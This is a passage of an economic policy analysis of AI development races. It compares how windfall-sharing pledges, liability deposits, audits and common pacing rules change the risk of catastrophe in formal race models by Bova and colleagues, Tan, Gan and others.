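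Under the formula, firms gain more from an early pledge when the race is more dangerous, because they expect less without the pledge and so give up less by signing. The table applies the formula to several races in which information is public once the race starts.

| Firms | $\mu$ | Enmity | Risk without a pledge | Expected payoff without a pledge | Highest acceptable $d$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
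| 2 | 10 | 0.5 | 5% | 0.71 | 0.29 |
| 2 | 2 | 0.5 | 23% | 0.58 | 0.42 |
| 3 | 2 | 0.5 | 32% | 0.46 | 0.54 |
| 5 | 2 | 0.5 | 45% | 0.33 | 0.67 |
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 42% | 0.29 | 0.71 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 67% | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| 5 | 0.5 | 1 | 92% | 0.02 | 0.98 |

With three firms, the limit is already above the enmity of 0.5, so a firm could dislike the chosen causes more than it dislikes a rival's victory and still want to sign. In the most dangerous race in the table, a firm would want to sign even if it thought the donation only very slightly better than a disaster.

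These limits are for pledges of the entire prize, and a weaker pledge reduces the risk much less in the races where firms are most eager to sign. In that most dangerous race, a half pledge with $d = 0.25$ would quadruple each firm's expected payoff, from 0.017 to 0.069, so every firm should want it. But the risk of disaster would fall only from 92 to 85 percent. Even if every firm signed, that would be poor evidence that the race had become safe.

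Bova and colleagues advise policymakers not to make a race more dangerous in order to attract signatures, because negotiations for a strong pledge might fail or produce a weaker one, and the added danger would remain. They use the result to argue for proposing pledges even when competition is fierce, and it does address the worry that firms would sign only when little was at stake.

### Waiting until capabilities are known

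A late pledge can fit the gap between the leader and the runner-up. Suppose the leader would choose a safety level of $s$ without a pledge. The smallest pledge that makes it take every precaution shrinks enmity by exactly the factor $s$. Setting $(1-\tau)/(1-\tau d) = s$ gives

$$\tau = \frac{1-s}{1-sd}$$

The leader would otherwise expect $s$. With this pledge it receives $1-\tau d$ for certain, so it gains if $\tau d \le 1-s$. Substituting for $\tau$, and assuming $s$ is below 1, the condition becomes

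$$d \le \frac{1}{1+s}$$

If the leader gains from the pledge, so do the others.

Suppose enmity is 0.5 and the leader is ahead by 0.25. Without a pledge, the leader would choose a safety level of 0.5, which leaves an even chance of disaster. The firms can agree on a pledge that makes the race completely safe if their donation enmity is no more than two thirds. At $d = 0.25$, they need to pledge only 57 percent of the prize. The leader's expected payoff rises from 0.5 to 0.86, since it gives up a seventh of the prize's value and no longer risks losing everything.

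If the firms had signed an early pledge of the entire prize, this leader would receive 0.75. That is more than the 0.5 it could expect without a pledge, but less than 0.86, so the leader would want to renegotiate. Bova and colleagues accept that leaders will often want a weaker pledge, and see possible gains from letting firms renegotiate.

The limit $1/(1+s)$ is always above 0.5 when the leader would otherwise take some risk, and it approaches 1 for a leader that would otherwise take no precautions. Bova and colleagues average the limit over all possible gaps and compare it with the limit for an early pledge. In the main case, the averages are about 0.59 for late pledges and 0.42 for early ones. Early pledges do better in very competitive races. With five firms, $\mu = 2$ and full enmity, the early limit is about 0.93 and the average late limit is about 0.78. Bova and colleagues conclude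 that late pledges will often be easier to negotiate. They still warn against waiting, because a pledge takes time to arrange and safety research may need to start soon.

The average for late pledges is open to question, however, because it assigns a limit of 0.5 to leaders that would take every precaution anyway, and these are 56 percent of leaders in the main case. A pledge cannot make these leaders any safer and only costs them money, so they would refuse any positive pledge unless $d$ were zero. Counting their limit as zero lowers the average from 0.59 to about 0.31, below the figure for early pledges. Whether late pledges are easier to negotiate in the main case therefore depends on how one treats the races that need no pledge.

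Research on climate treaties gives a reason to expect that agreeing early is easier. Na and Shin (1998), in *International Environmental Agreements under Uncertainty*, argue that countries form coalitions more readily when they are similar, and are more alike before they learn who stands to gain most. Finus and Pintassilgo (2010), in a paper also titled *International Environmental Agreements under Uncertainty*, extended this model to any number of countries. In their version, three countries form a stable agreement if countries decide whether to join before learning how much each will benefit from lower emissions. If they learn first and there are at least four countries, only two do.

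If members can make side payments to each other, however, agreements made after learning are no smaller, and with nine or more countries they are larger on average. Countries with very different stakes gain more from dividing the work efficiently, and the payments let them share that gain.

When the leader is already safe, there is no such gain to share. Under the half pledge in the worked case, the leader loses 0.125 by signing and its rival gains 0.125, so the rival could at most make up the leader's loss exactly. At any higher donation enmity, the rival gains less than the leader loses, so no side payment would satisfy both. The parallel with climate treaties is also limited because countries in those models can stay outside an agreement and still enjoy the cleaner air, which isn't possible with a pledge that takes effect only if everyone signs.

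### Would the leader stay in?

Bova and colleagues conclude from the comparison of early and late pledges that early pledges are credible. They argue that firms that learn their relative positions would still prefer the existing pledge to none, so they have no reason to leave in the middle of the race. They say in one place that firms would rarely want to withdraw and in another that firms have no incentive to. The second statement is too strong even within the model.

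The half pledge from the worked case shows why. After the capabilities become public, a leader that is well ahead can expect 0.875 if it stays in. If it leaves and the pledge lapses, it can expect its own safety level, $\Delta/0.5$, up to a maximum of 1. Leaving is therefore better whenever the gap is more than about 0.44, which happens in 61 percent of races. This includes the 56 percent in which the leader would be fully safe without the pledge, and in the rest it would be nearly so. Leaders would want to leave a costlier pledge more often. With a pledge of the entire prize and $d = 0.4$, the leader would want to leave in 72 percent of races, although both firms were right to sign at the start.

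Economists who study informal insurance have long treated this as the central problem. *Informal Insurance Arrangements in Village Economies* (Ligon, Thomas and Worrall, 1997) models households that promise to help each other but face only limited penalties for breaking the promise, and assumes that a household will renege if it gains more than it loses. *Risk Sharing in Village Economies Revisited* points out that in such models people are tempted to default only in good times, when it is their turn to pay. For an AI firm, the equivalent of good times is discovering that it has a long lead. The average firm may still favor the pledge at that point, but the firm with the long lead is the most likely to owe money.

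These departures are common but add fairly little risk. A leader leaves the half pledge only if it would choose a safety level above 0.875 on its own, so the risk it brings back is at most 12.5 percent and usually zero. If leaders could leave freely, provided they did so openly and before anyone chose a safety level, the overall risk in the worked case would rise only from 13.6 to 13.9 percent. For the full pledge with $d = 0.4$, it would rise from zero to about 3 percent, still far below the 23 percent without any pledge. The good causes, however, would receive nothing in most races.

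This reassurance assumes that a leader knows exactly how far ahead it is. A company that overestimated its lead might leave a pledge it still needed, and its rivals might not agree that the race was over.

The comparison also covers only the period before anyone has won. During the race, a leader that would otherwise take risks has a selfish reason to keep the pledge in force, because the pledge makes its rival less dangerous and lets the leader be more careful. That reason is gone once the leader has built a safe AI. Under the half pledge, it would then have 0.875 if it paid and 1 if it refused, however close the race had been. A firm's willingness to stay in the pledge during the race is therefore little evidence of whether it would pay after winning.

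## Models of when to deploy and how fast to develop

In the 2013 race model, with or without a windfall clause, developers choose how careful to be, but the model doesn't include time. In two newer models, they choose when to release a dangerous system or how quickly to build it, so cutting corners means leaving too little time for safety research. Both newer models can be used to calculate how much of the prize the winner would have to share.

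### Deploying at an expected loss

In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, which Tan published in 2025 and revised in May 2026, two developers can each deploy artificial general intelligence at any moment. A deployment is safe with probability $p$, which rises with the time $t$ spent on safety research:

$$p = 1 - e^{-\lambda t}$$

Here $\lambda$ measures how quickly the research raises $p$. At $\lambda = 0.5$ a year, $p$ reaches 80 percent after 3.2 years and 90 percent after 4.6.

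Whoever deploys first is the leader and pays a deployment cost $I$. If the system is safe, it is worth $V$, of which the other developer (the follower) receives a fraction $S$. If it is unsafe, both developers lose $D$. Their expected payoffs are

$$\begin{aligned} \text{leader} &= (1-S)\,pV - (1-p)D - I \\ \text{follower} &= S\,pV - (1-p)D \end{aligned}$$

A developer that expects its rival to deploy compares these two lines. The expected loss from a catastrophe, $(1-p)D$, is the same in both, so it cancels. Going first is better when

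$$V > V_{\text{first}} = \frac{I}{(1-2S)\,p}$$

and $D$ does not appear in this threshold at all. Holding back gives the follower no protection, because the leader's system is just as likely to fail and the failure hurts both. Tan contrasts this with a nuclear standoff, where holding fire keeps the peace, so a more destructive war makes a first strike less attractive.

The leader can expect a profit only when its own payoff is above zero, which requires

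$$V > V_{\text{profit}} = \frac{I + (1-p)D}{(1-S)\,p}$$

Suppose $p = 0.8$, $I = 1$, $D = 10$ and the winner shares nothing. Going first is better than following if the prize is worth more than 1.25, but deployment is profitable only if it is worth more than 3.75. For a prize of 2, the leader expects to lose 1.4 and the follower 2, so each would rather lead. Tan calls the range between the two thresholds the "suicide region". If the catastrophe is ten times worse ($D = 100$), the upper threshold rises to 26.25 and the lower one stays at 1.25, which makes deployment much less attractive without making either developer more willing to wait.

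This reasoning assumes that somebody will deploy. If both developers held back, each would get zero, which is better than losing 1.4. A developer that was sure its rival would wait would therefore wait too, at least until the prize had grown enough to make deployment profitable. Tan thinks voluntary pauses are unlikely to work because they leave the payoffs unchanged. But the result also depends on fear of the rival, and in Fudenberg and Koh's models the danger itself can hold rivals back.

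### The share that closes the gap

A larger share for the follower raises $V_{\text{first}}$. Tan looks for the share that raises it to the point where the two developers together break even. Their payoffs add up to $pV - 2(1-p)D - I$, in which $S$ has dropped out because sharing only moves money between them. They break even at

$$V_{\text{joint}} = \frac{I + 2(1-p)D}{p}$$

Setting $V_{\text{first}}$ equal to $V_{\text{joint}}$ gives

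$$\frac{I}{1-2S} = I + 2(1-p)D \quad\Longrightarrow\quad S^* = \frac{(1-p)D}{I + 2(1-p)D}$$

The same share also closes the gap between the point where a developer would go first and the point where going first is profitable, although Tan's proof uses only the joint threshold. At $S^*$, the leader's and follower's payoffs are equal and sum to zero, so both are zero and the leader breaks even.

With $p = 0.8$ and $I = 1$, $S^*$ is 0.40 if each developer loses 10 in a catastrophe and 0.49 if each loses 100. The table shows the effects of smaller and larger shares.

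| Rival's share | Going first beats following above | Deployment is profitable above, $D = 10$ | Deployment is profitable above, $D = 100$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.25 | 3.75 | 26.25 |
| 10 percent | 1.56 | 4.17 | 29.17 |
| 25 percent | 2.50 | 5.00 | 35.00 |
| 40 percent | 6.25 | 6.25 | 43.75 |
| 45 percent | 12.50 | 6.82 | 47.73 |
| 48.8 percent | 51.25 | 7.32 | 51.25 |

Small shares have little effect. Giving the rival a quarter of the prize only doubles the threshold value at which developers start to preempt each other. Close to one half, a few percentage points make a large difference. For the worse catastrophe, the required share is 48.8 percent, and a pledge of 45 percent leaves the threshold at less than a quarter of the level it should reach.

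That would be a serious problem for anyone drafting a pledge, since nobody knows $D$ or $p$ precisely. Tan advises erring on the high side, because the losses from deploying late are finite and mostly recoverable, while those from deploying early may not be. This advice is easy to follow because $S^*$ in the formula never exceeds one half, so an equal split is enough however bad the catastrophe.

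The formula and the joint threshold also count only the two developers' losses, although Tan describes the threshold as the social optimum. If the milder catastrophe also caused outsiders a loss of 1,000, deployment would not be worthwhile for society until the prize reached about 256, and the share needed to delay deployment that long would rise from 40 to 49.8 percent.

Sharing above $S^*$ can also delay the deployment of a safe and valuable system. At an equal split, the follower receives as much as the leader and avoids the deployment cost, so each developer would rather the other deployed first. Tan treats the extra delay as a useful buffer, which seems reasonable if the deployment cost is small compared with the prize, making the disagreement over who goes first short.

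A pledge to good causes would have to be much larger than a payment to the rival to have the same effect. If the winner donates a fraction $\tau$, both developers get any satisfaction the donation brings, so that satisfaction cancels out, as the catastrophe does. The threshold becomes $I/\bigl((1-\tau)p\bigr)$. Raising it to 6.25 requires a donation of 80 percent, twice the direct payment, and raising it to 51.25 requires almost 98 percent. Donating half the prize, the most that GovAI's proposal allows, would raise it only to 2.5.

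This threshold does not depend on how much the developers value the causes. Even a donation that none of them values delays deployment in this model, because the leader has to recover the cost $I$ from what it keeps. Such a donation had no effect in the 2013 race.

### A deposit instead of a share

Tan's other remedy is private liability. Before deploying, a developer would put money into escrow or a catastrophe bond, and it would forfeit the money if it deployed without an independent safety certificate. The penalty has to come before any catastrophe, since a court could hardly collect it after a global one. If the leader alone stands to lose an additional amount $C$ when its system fails, the threshold for going first becomes

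$$V_{\text{first}} = \frac{I + (1-p)\,C}{(1-2S)\,p}$$

With no sharing, this reaches the joint threshold when $C = 2D$, meaning the leader's additional penalty equals the total harm that the two developers would suffer.

In the example with $D = 10$, the penalty would have to be 20, more than three times the prize at which deployment becomes worthwhile. Tan concedes that no company or government could put up twice the cost of global ruin, and thinks the method is best suited to severe accidents that society would survive. Combining liability with sharing can reduce the required penalty, which falls from 20 to 7.5 if the rival receives a quarter of the prize.

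The required sum may be smaller still, because the proposed penalty is more certain than the one in the equation. In the equation, the leader loses the sum only if its system fails, whereas under the proposal a developer loses its escrow whenever it deploys without a certificate, even if nothing goes wrong. With no sharing, a deposit of $2(1-p)D$, or 4 in the example, would stop a developer from deploying an uncertified system for any prize below 6.25. The reliability of the certificates would then matter a great deal.

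### When developers think they are the safer one

The catastrophe term cancels only if both developers expect the same risk whoever deploys. Many people who build AI believe that they are more careful than their competitors. In a winner-take-all race, a developer that rates its own chance of a safe deployment at $p_{\text{own}}$ and its rival's at $p_{\text{rival}}$ gains

$$p_{\text{own}}V - I + D\,(p_{\text{own}} - p_{\text{rival}})$$

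by going first. Tan calls the last term the "saviour premium". It grows with $D$, so the developers most worried about catastrophe have the strongest reason to hurry.

A small difference in confidence can be enough to make a developer prefer going first, whatever the prize is worth. If the developer puts its own chance at 80 percent and its rival's at 70, then at $D = 10$ the premium is 1, which covers the whole deployment cost. The rival may believe the same thing in reverse, in which case at least one of them is wrong.

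Tan works out the premium only for a race without sharing. With sharing, the gain from going first is

$$\bigl[(1-S)\,p_{\text{own}} - S\,p_{\text{rival}}\bigr]V - I + D\,(p_{\text{own}} - p_{\text{rival}})$$

An equal split no longer removes the incentive to go first. In the example, the rival's share would have to exceed 53 percent to do so, or 83 percent at $D = 100$ and a prize of 20. Money can offset some distrust, but evidence about each other's safety work would address it more directly, which is a good reason to combine a sharing pledge with outside audits.

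Distrust also affects how developers respond to an accident. If developers think they are equally safe, a frightening but survivable accident raises their estimate of $D$ but does not change the threshold for going first. If each thinks it is safer than its rivals, the accident makes each more eager to go first. Tan therefore expects such accidents to slow a race only if they lead to liability or sharing rules.

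In Tan's analysis, monitoring can make a race safer or more dangerous. A leader that can see its rival is years behind has time to be careful. But if the rival can see that the leader is nearly ready, it may rush out an unsafe system to avoid losing everything. Tan therefore recommends combining monitoring with sharing, because a rival that will receive a share of the gains has less to lose if the leader finishes first.

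### What makes a lab accept a month of delay

In Tan's model, developers have a system they could release and must decide whether to wait. Gan's model is about developers who are still building a system and must decide how fast to go. Gan's model covers a takeoff period, which starts when AI can automate machine learning engineering and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field.

Each lab divides its computing power among serving customers, research that makes its models more capable, and safety research. The safety share is fixed at 5 percent, so each lab chooses only how to split the rest between customers and capability research. At full speed, half of its total computing power goes to capability research. Slower development lets safety knowledge build up before each new level of capability. With the baseline inputs, a year of safety research reduces the danger at every later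 level to about 36 percent of what it would have been. But slower development also means more months with models that are already dangerous, so it doesn't automatically reduce risk.

The model adds up the monthly hazard over the whole period into a cumulative hazard $H$, and the probability of catastrophe is $1 - e^{-H}$. If that probability is 75 percent, $H$ is about 1.39. The value of a month, $m$, is how much $H$ falls if all the labs take a month longer.

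A catastrophe at any lab destroys every lab's stake. If there is none, each of the $N$ labs keeps a company worth $B$, and one of them also wins a prize worth $\Pi$. The contested fraction of the industry's value is

$$f = \frac{\Pi}{\Pi + NB}$$

The baseline has three labs and $\Pi = 3B$. If each lab is worth 1, the prize is worth 3, the total is 6, and $f$ is 0.5.

Now suppose one lab accepts a month of delay while the others do not. Since it contributes only one $N$th of the industry's danger, $H$ falls by $m/N$. The lab pays for this in two ways. It receives everything a month later, which costs it a fraction $r$ of its stake, where $r$ is the monthly discount rate. It is also less likely to win. Each month of lead multiplies a lab's odds against a rival by $e^{\kappa}$, so among equal labs a small delay lowers the chance of winning by $\kappa(N-1)/N^2$ per month. Multiplying by the prize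 and dividing by the lab's expected stake gives a loss of $\kappa(N-1)f/N$. The delay is worthwhile if

$$\frac{m}{N} \ge r + \frac{\kappa(N-1)f}{N}$$

or, after multiplying by $N$,

$$m \ge \underbrace{r}_{\text{discounting}} + \underbrace{(N-1)\,r}_{\text{hazard externality}} + \underbrace{\kappa(N-1)f}_{\text{contest}}$$

Gan calls the right-hand side the lab's hurdle. In the baseline, $r$ is 0.25 percent a month and $\kappa$ is 0.075, a value at which a lab one year ahead of two rivals who are level with each other wins 55 percent of the time. The hurdle is then about 8.3 percent, with 0.25 percent from discounting, 0.5 percent from the hazard externality and 7.5 percent from the contest.

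At that hurdle, a racing lab accepts a month of delay only if the same delay by every lab would lower the probability of catastrophe from 75 to about 73 percent. Under a common rule that sets one pace for every lab, the hurdle is only 0.25 percent. Whoever sets the rule counts all of the danger and can ignore the contest because some lab will win the prize at any common pace. The labs would then accept a month of delay even if it lowered the probability by less than a tenth of a percentage point.

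### Splitting the prize among three labs

The model does not include a sharing pledge, but one is easy to add. Suppose the winner puts half the prize into a pot that all three labs, including the winner, divide equally. The prize is 3, so each lab receives 0.5 for certain and 1.5 remains to be won. Each lab's certain stake rises from 1 to 1.5, while the industry's total value stays at 6. The contested fraction therefore falls from 0.5 to 0.25, which halves the contest part of the hurdle.

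Gan reports this case to check how the results depend on the size of the prize. In it, the labs reduce capability research from 50 to about 8 percent of their computing power, the takeoff period lengthens from 18 to 29 months, and the probability of catastrophe falls from 75 to 49 percent. The table compares other ways of dividing the prize. The figures for donated money and for paying only the losers come from applying the hurdle formula to the published results, and the other figures are Gan's.

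| What happens to the prize | Contested fraction | Hurdle, percent a month | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| The winner keeps it all | 0.50 | 8.3 | 75% |
| Half goes to causes no lab values | 0.33 | 5.8 | Just under 60% |
| Half is split among all three labs | 0.25 | 4.5 | 49% |
| Half is split between the two losers | 0.125 | 2.6 | About 32% |
| All of it is split equally, so there is no contest | 0 | 0.75 | 12% |
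| A common rule sets the pace | Does not affect the pace | 0.25 | 6% |

Sharing the first half of the prize gives a reduction of 26 percentage points, and sharing the rest gives another 37. Tan's thresholds and Bova and colleagues' results also show that the last part of a pledge helps most.

Who receives the money matters as much as how much the winner gives up. If the winner pledges half the prize and all three labs divide that half, the winner gets some of it back and ends up with two thirds of the prize, while each loser gets a sixth. If only the losers divide it, the winner ends up with half the prize and each loser with a quarter, so the prize spread (the gap between the winner's share and a loser's) is half as large. Tan's 40 percent for a single rival is also a very strong pledge by this measure, because it closes four fifths of the spread.

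Donating part of the prize helps here too, even if no lab cares about the causes, because the labs own companies that a catastrophe would destroy, and a smaller prize gives them less reason to gamble with those companies. The 2013 race model leaves out this potential loss. If each of three labs values a donated dollar at 33 cents, donating half the prize slows them exactly as much as splitting that half equally among them, since an equal split also gives each lab 33 cents of every dollar. This is encouraging for pledges that benefit the public, but it depends on the labs having a good deal to lose. A young company with little value apart from its chance of winning would respond less.

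Labs would also have to pledge more of the prize to hold the risk down if the contest became more intense. The contest part depends on the product of $\kappa$ and the contested fraction, so if an early lead mattered twice as much as Gan assumes, sharing half the prize would only bring the risk back to 75 percent. With four labs at the baseline $\kappa$, the same pledge would leave a risk of about 60 percent.

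### Scenario numbers

All these probabilities are scenario calculations, based mainly on a worked example in *How to pace the US frontier*, a set of policy proposals from the AI Futures Project, which also publishes AI forecasts. The example assumes three leading companies, a full-speed takeoff that lasts a year and a half and carries a 75 percent chance of AI takeover, and regulation that reduces that chance to about 40 percent. The group offers these numbers "for the sake of example" and says it is highly uncertain about both the speed of takeoff and the difficulty of making AI safe.

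Gan adds assumptions that matter just as much for sharing. He assumes that a 12-month pause would achieve the drop from 75 to 40 percent, which determines how much safety each month of delay adds, and that racing labs spend half their computing power on capability research. At that speed, discounting and the hazard externality can explain only a small part of the hurdle, so Gan attributes the rest to the contest. The 7.5 percent is therefore a residual, and nobody has measured how much a month's lead is worth to an AI company. Labs might also hurry for reasons that the model omits, such as revenue during the takeoff period or fear of a foreign rival.

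Sharing helps less in the model if AI is less dangerous. When Gan lowers the full-speed risk to 25 percent and refits the model, the racing hurdle falls from 8.3 to 1.7 percent a month. A pledge to share the whole prize equally would then reduce the risk from 25 to about 10 percent, and a common rule would reduce it to about 4 percent. The pledge closes 69 percent of the gap between racing and the common rule, compared with 91 percent in the baseline.

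If the risk at full speed is below about 12 percent, discounting and the hazard externality are enough to explain why labs move so fast, even without the contest, so a sharing pledge would not slow them down. Gan notes that the median AI researcher in surveys puts the risk at 5 to 10 percent. But those answers cover all possible futures, and the risk in a future with a full-speed takeoff should be higher.

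The effect of ending the contest also depends on what else has changed. Ending it first closes 91 percent of the baseline gap. If each lab already counted all the danger from its own research, the risk would have fallen from 75 to 33 percent, and ending the contest would close only the remaining 39 percent of the gap. The two forces multiply each other because a lab that ignores two thirds of the danger it creates is easier to tempt with a prize. Gan averages the results from the two orders to get 65 percent, or 44 percent in the less dangerous case. The figures for ending the contest first are the right ones for a pledge adopted without strong liability rules, because the hazard externality would remain.

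The length of the takeoff affects the speed of the race more than it affects the value of sharing. If the takeoff would last less than about 13 months at full speed, no value of $\kappa$ makes labs choose to spend exactly half their computing power on capability research. A takeoff that short is quite plausible, since the AI Futures Project's median forecasts for this stretch range from 9 to 18 months. If $\kappa$ stays at its baseline value, labs facing a 9- or 12-month takeoff spend as much on capability as the model allows, but ending the contest still closes about 91 percent of the gap.

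The slowest results deserve the most suspicion. Under the common rule, labs use 0.06 percent of their computing power for capability research and take 69 months to finish. A formula fitted to labs that use half is unlikely to describe research at that scale, and three American companies are unlikely to be able to go that slowly for nearly six years while foreign developers do nothing. If the common rule may delay completion by no more than 12 months, it lowers the risk only to 47 percent, close to the 49 percent from sharing half the prize, which takes nearly as long.

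### Audits and open research

The White House Accord does not change the labs' hurdle, so it does not slow the race in Gan's model. If anything, the signing encouraged speed. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, listed "press ahead" first among the accord's terms, and the president backed a rapid expansion of data centers, according to *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (The Straits Times, 2026).

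The Accord's audits could still reduce risk if they led companies to do more safety research. If they raised the safety share at every lab from 5 to 25 percent, the probability of catastrophe would fall from 75 to 54 percent, but the labs would also increase capability research from 50 to 75 percent of their computing power, the most the model allows. When AI is safer, each month of delay reduces risk by less, so the labs have less reason to wait. If audits instead made safety research more productive, the labs' faster development would cancel 26 to 34 percent of the benefit.

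Ending the contest would prevent most of that response. With a 25 percent safety share and no contest, the labs would spend under 3 percent of their computing power on capability research, and the risk would be about 8 percent. The model doesn't test the audits themselves, so it cannot show whether auditors would catch a lab that was hiding a problem, which is probably their most important job.

A promise by one lab to slow down reduces risk much less than a rule that all three labs follow. If a single lab adopts the pace of the common rule, its two rivals reduce capability research from 50 to 35 percent, and the risk falls to 57 percent. This reduction in risk is 27 percent of what the same pace would achieve if every lab followed it. An unenforced promise by all three would not last, since each lab would gain by speeding up again.

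Labs could also share their research instead of their winnings. If every lab published its capability findings immediately, none could get ahead, and each lab's work would advance them all. This would end the contest, as sharing the whole prize would. It would also remove the hazard externality, because a lab that sped up the common frontier would face the full danger along with the full benefit, so the labs would slow to the pace of the common rule. In practice, labs publish late and keep some findings private, which restores part of the advantage of being ahead. Foreign developers could also read everything published.

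## Assumptions under which sharing helps less or does harm

In the models so far, raising the loser's share never makes a developer less careful. But those models leave out the cost of safety work or fix how much developers spend on it. They also assume that the winner can share the prize and that a pledge attracts no new competitors. Under other assumptions, a pledge can lose much of its effect, and in a few cases it makes the race more dangerous.

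### Safety work that costs money

In the 2013 model of the race, precautions only slow a team down. Real developers also spend money on them, for salaries and computing power. A developer that has agreed to share the prize still pays the full cost of its safety work but keeps only part of the gains that work protects.

As an illustration, take a developer with no rivals that has pledged a fraction $S$ of a prize worth 1. If a safety level of $s$ costs $s^2/2$, the developer expects

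$$(1-S)\,s - \frac{s^2}{2}$$

A small increase in safety earns the developer $1-S$ per unit and costs it $s$ per unit, so it raises safety only to $s = 1-S$. Without a pledge ($S = 0$), it would choose complete safety ($s = 1$). If it pledges half the prize ($S = 1/2$), the chance of disaster is 50 percent, all of it caused by the pledge.

In *Moral Hazard in Teams* (1982), the economist Bengt Holmström analyzed what happens when the members of a team divide everything they produce among themselves. Each member bears the full burden of its own effort but receives only part of the extra output. If nobody can observe effort, the members work too little, and no way of dividing the whole output solves the problem. The result suggests combining a pledge to share gains with audits, because the problem arises when effort is hidden, and an auditor who can see the safety work removes that condition.

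A developer that does have a rival also benefits from the pledge in the usual way, since losing costs it less. To compare the two effects, suppose two equal firms do not know their capabilities, and a safety level of $s$ costs each of them $ks^2/2$, whether it wins or loses. A firm that adds a little safety gains $(1-S)/2$ per unit, because it wins half the time and keeps $1-S$. It pays $ks$ in money and loses another $(1-2S)s/\mu$ because it wins less often. These balance at

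$$s = \frac{1-S}{2\left[(1-2S)/\mu + k\right]}$$

up to a maximum of 1. In this illustration, sharing makes firms more careful if $k$ is below $1/\mu$ and less careful if $k$ is above it.

At $\mu = 0.5$, sharing does harm only if complete safety would cost more than the entire prize, which seems unlikely for AI. But smaller safety costs can still make a pledge much less effective. If safety work cost nothing, an equal split would lower the risk of disaster from 75 percent to zero. If complete safety costs half the prize ($k = 1$), the same split lowers it only from 83 to 75 percent.

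At $\mu = 2$, sharing starts to do harm when complete safety costs a quarter of the prize. With $k = 1$, an equal split then raises the risk from 67 to 75 percent. Capability usually decides such a race, so firms have little to gain by cutting corners even without a pledge to share. But the pledge still reduces their return on safety spending.

Letting firms deduct safety spending before calculating the share would help. In the example with one developer, this makes complete safety the best choice again for any share up to about 79 percent. GovAI's clause applies to profits, so it may already allow some of this deduction. But developers do most of their safety work years before any windfall, so profits in the windfall year may not reflect its cost.

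A related problem arises when the loser's safety work also matters. Emery-Xu and colleagues point out that real races involve a series of tests, some run by the side that eventually loses. In their model, each side then neglects safety because part of the benefit goes to its rival, which they call a public-good effect. Their formula gives a safety level of 0.25 when two sides at $\mu = 0.5$ know nothing about their capabilities, luck has no effect and enmity is 1. In that case, making both sides' precautions count equally lowers the safety level to 0.125.

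Sharing is more effective when safety depends on both sides' precautions, not just the winner's, because a side that gains from its rival's success also cares about its own contribution to that success. For example, halving enmity triples the safety level to 0.375 in this case, but only doubles it when only the winner's precautions matter.

### Stakes that money cannot cover

Control and security are much harder to share than profit. Emery-Xu and colleagues argue that it makes little sense to treat the outcome of a race for transformative military technology as something rivals can bargain to divide, since the winner may gain a sudden and lasting advantage over everyone else.

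Suppose the winner cannot share 60 percent of the prize and gives its rival half of the remaining 40 percent. Winning safely is then worth 0.8 and losing safely 0.2, so effective enmity falls only from 1 to 0.75. For two teams at $\mu = 0.5$ that know each other's capabilities, the risk of disaster falls from 83 to 78 percent. The table extends this example to other cases, with the winner always giving its rival half of whatever it can share.

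| Part of the prize that cannot be shared | Effective enmity | Risk at $\mu = 0.5$ | Risk at $\mu = 2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0% | 0% |
| 20 percent | 0.33 | 52% | 16% |
| 40 percent | 0.57 | 71% | 26% |
| 60 percent | 0.75 | 78% | 33% |
| 80 percent | 0.89 | 81% | 38% |
| All of it | 1 | 83% | 42% |

Sharing reduces risk much less if even a small part of the prize can't be shared. At $\mu = 0.5$, an equal split eliminates the risk if the winner can share everything, but more than half of the original risk remains if a fifth of the prize can't be shared. The difference is this large because the last part of a pledge helps most, as found earlier, and unshareable stakes prevent the winner from pledging that part.

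The winner could compensate by giving up more than half of the money. In the 60 percent case, giving up all of it would make winning worth 0.6 and losing safely worth 0.4, and would lower the risk at $\mu = 0.5$ to 52 percent. But a company's shareholders would probably object to receiving none of the profit from winning the race.

How much of the gap is unshareable depends on who is racing and for what. Emery-Xu and colleagues trace enmity to existing hostility and to the size of the advantage the technology brings. They suggest that the United States would have taken fewer risks with the atomic bomb if its competitor had been Britain instead of Nazi Germany. A race for a slightly better fighter jet would involve little corner-cutting even between bitter rivals, because losing would not matter much. By this reasoning, sharing money should work best between companies that disagree mainly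 about who gets the revenue, and worst between governments that fear each other.

Rivals can sometimes share such stakes in kind. Under the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, most states gave up nuclear weapons and received help with peaceful nuclear technology. An AI developer could similarly promise its rivals access to the winning system, which would cover part of what they fear losing. However, the treaty is weak evidence that such sharing slows a race. Emery-Xu and colleagues attribute the restraint of most non-nuclear states to their wide and visible gap with the nuclear powers, which made racing futile. They note that North Korea, whose enmity was higher, pursued nuclear weapons anyway.

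### When every rival wants speed

A sharing pledge reduces the desire to beat a rival, but developers may also want to go fast because faster progress earns them all more money. *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* separates these motives. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, each of two firms can choose any speed from 0 (a pause) to 1 (full speed) and change it at any time. Safety research advances at a fixed speed $g$ below 1. There is no danger unless a firm gets ahead of the safety research, in which case a disaster can happen at any moment and would permanently end both firms' profits.

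A firm's profit grows at a rate $\alpha$ with its own capability and shrinks at a rate $\beta$ with its rival's. Since $\alpha$ is larger than $\beta$, both firms earn more if they advance together. Their profits grow at the rate $\alpha - \beta$ if both race, and at $g(\alpha - \beta)$ if both keep to the pace of safety research. Racing together therefore adds $(1-g)(\alpha-\beta)$ to their growth rate, but it also brings the danger.

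In the simplest version, the danger per unit of time is a constant, $h$, whenever the frontier is ahead of the safety research. The outcome depends on where $h$ lies relative to two cutoffs:

- If $h$ is below $(1-g)(\alpha-\beta)$, both firms do better by racing than by holding back together. Racing is an equilibrium, and permanent restraint by two equal firms is not.
- If $h$ is between $(1-g)(\alpha-\beta)$ and $(1-g)\alpha$, racing and restraint are both equilibria. The firms would both be better off with restraint, but neither can bring it about by slowing down alone if its rival always races.
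- If $h$ is above $(1-g)\alpha$, restraint is an equilibrium and constant racing is not.

The upper cutoff comes from the case of a firm slightly ahead of a rival that never slows down. If the leader briefly slows to the pace of safety research, it loses growth of $(1-g)\alpha$ but avoids the danger $h$ during that time. When $h$ is larger than $(1-g)\alpha$, the leader slows down even without a promise from its rival.

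The table uses illustrative values of $\alpha = 2$, $\beta = 1$, $g = 0.5$ and a discount rate of 5, which put the cutoffs at 0.5 and 1. It shows the present value of each firm's profits as a multiple of its current profit flow, starting when the firms are tied and capability is level with safety research.

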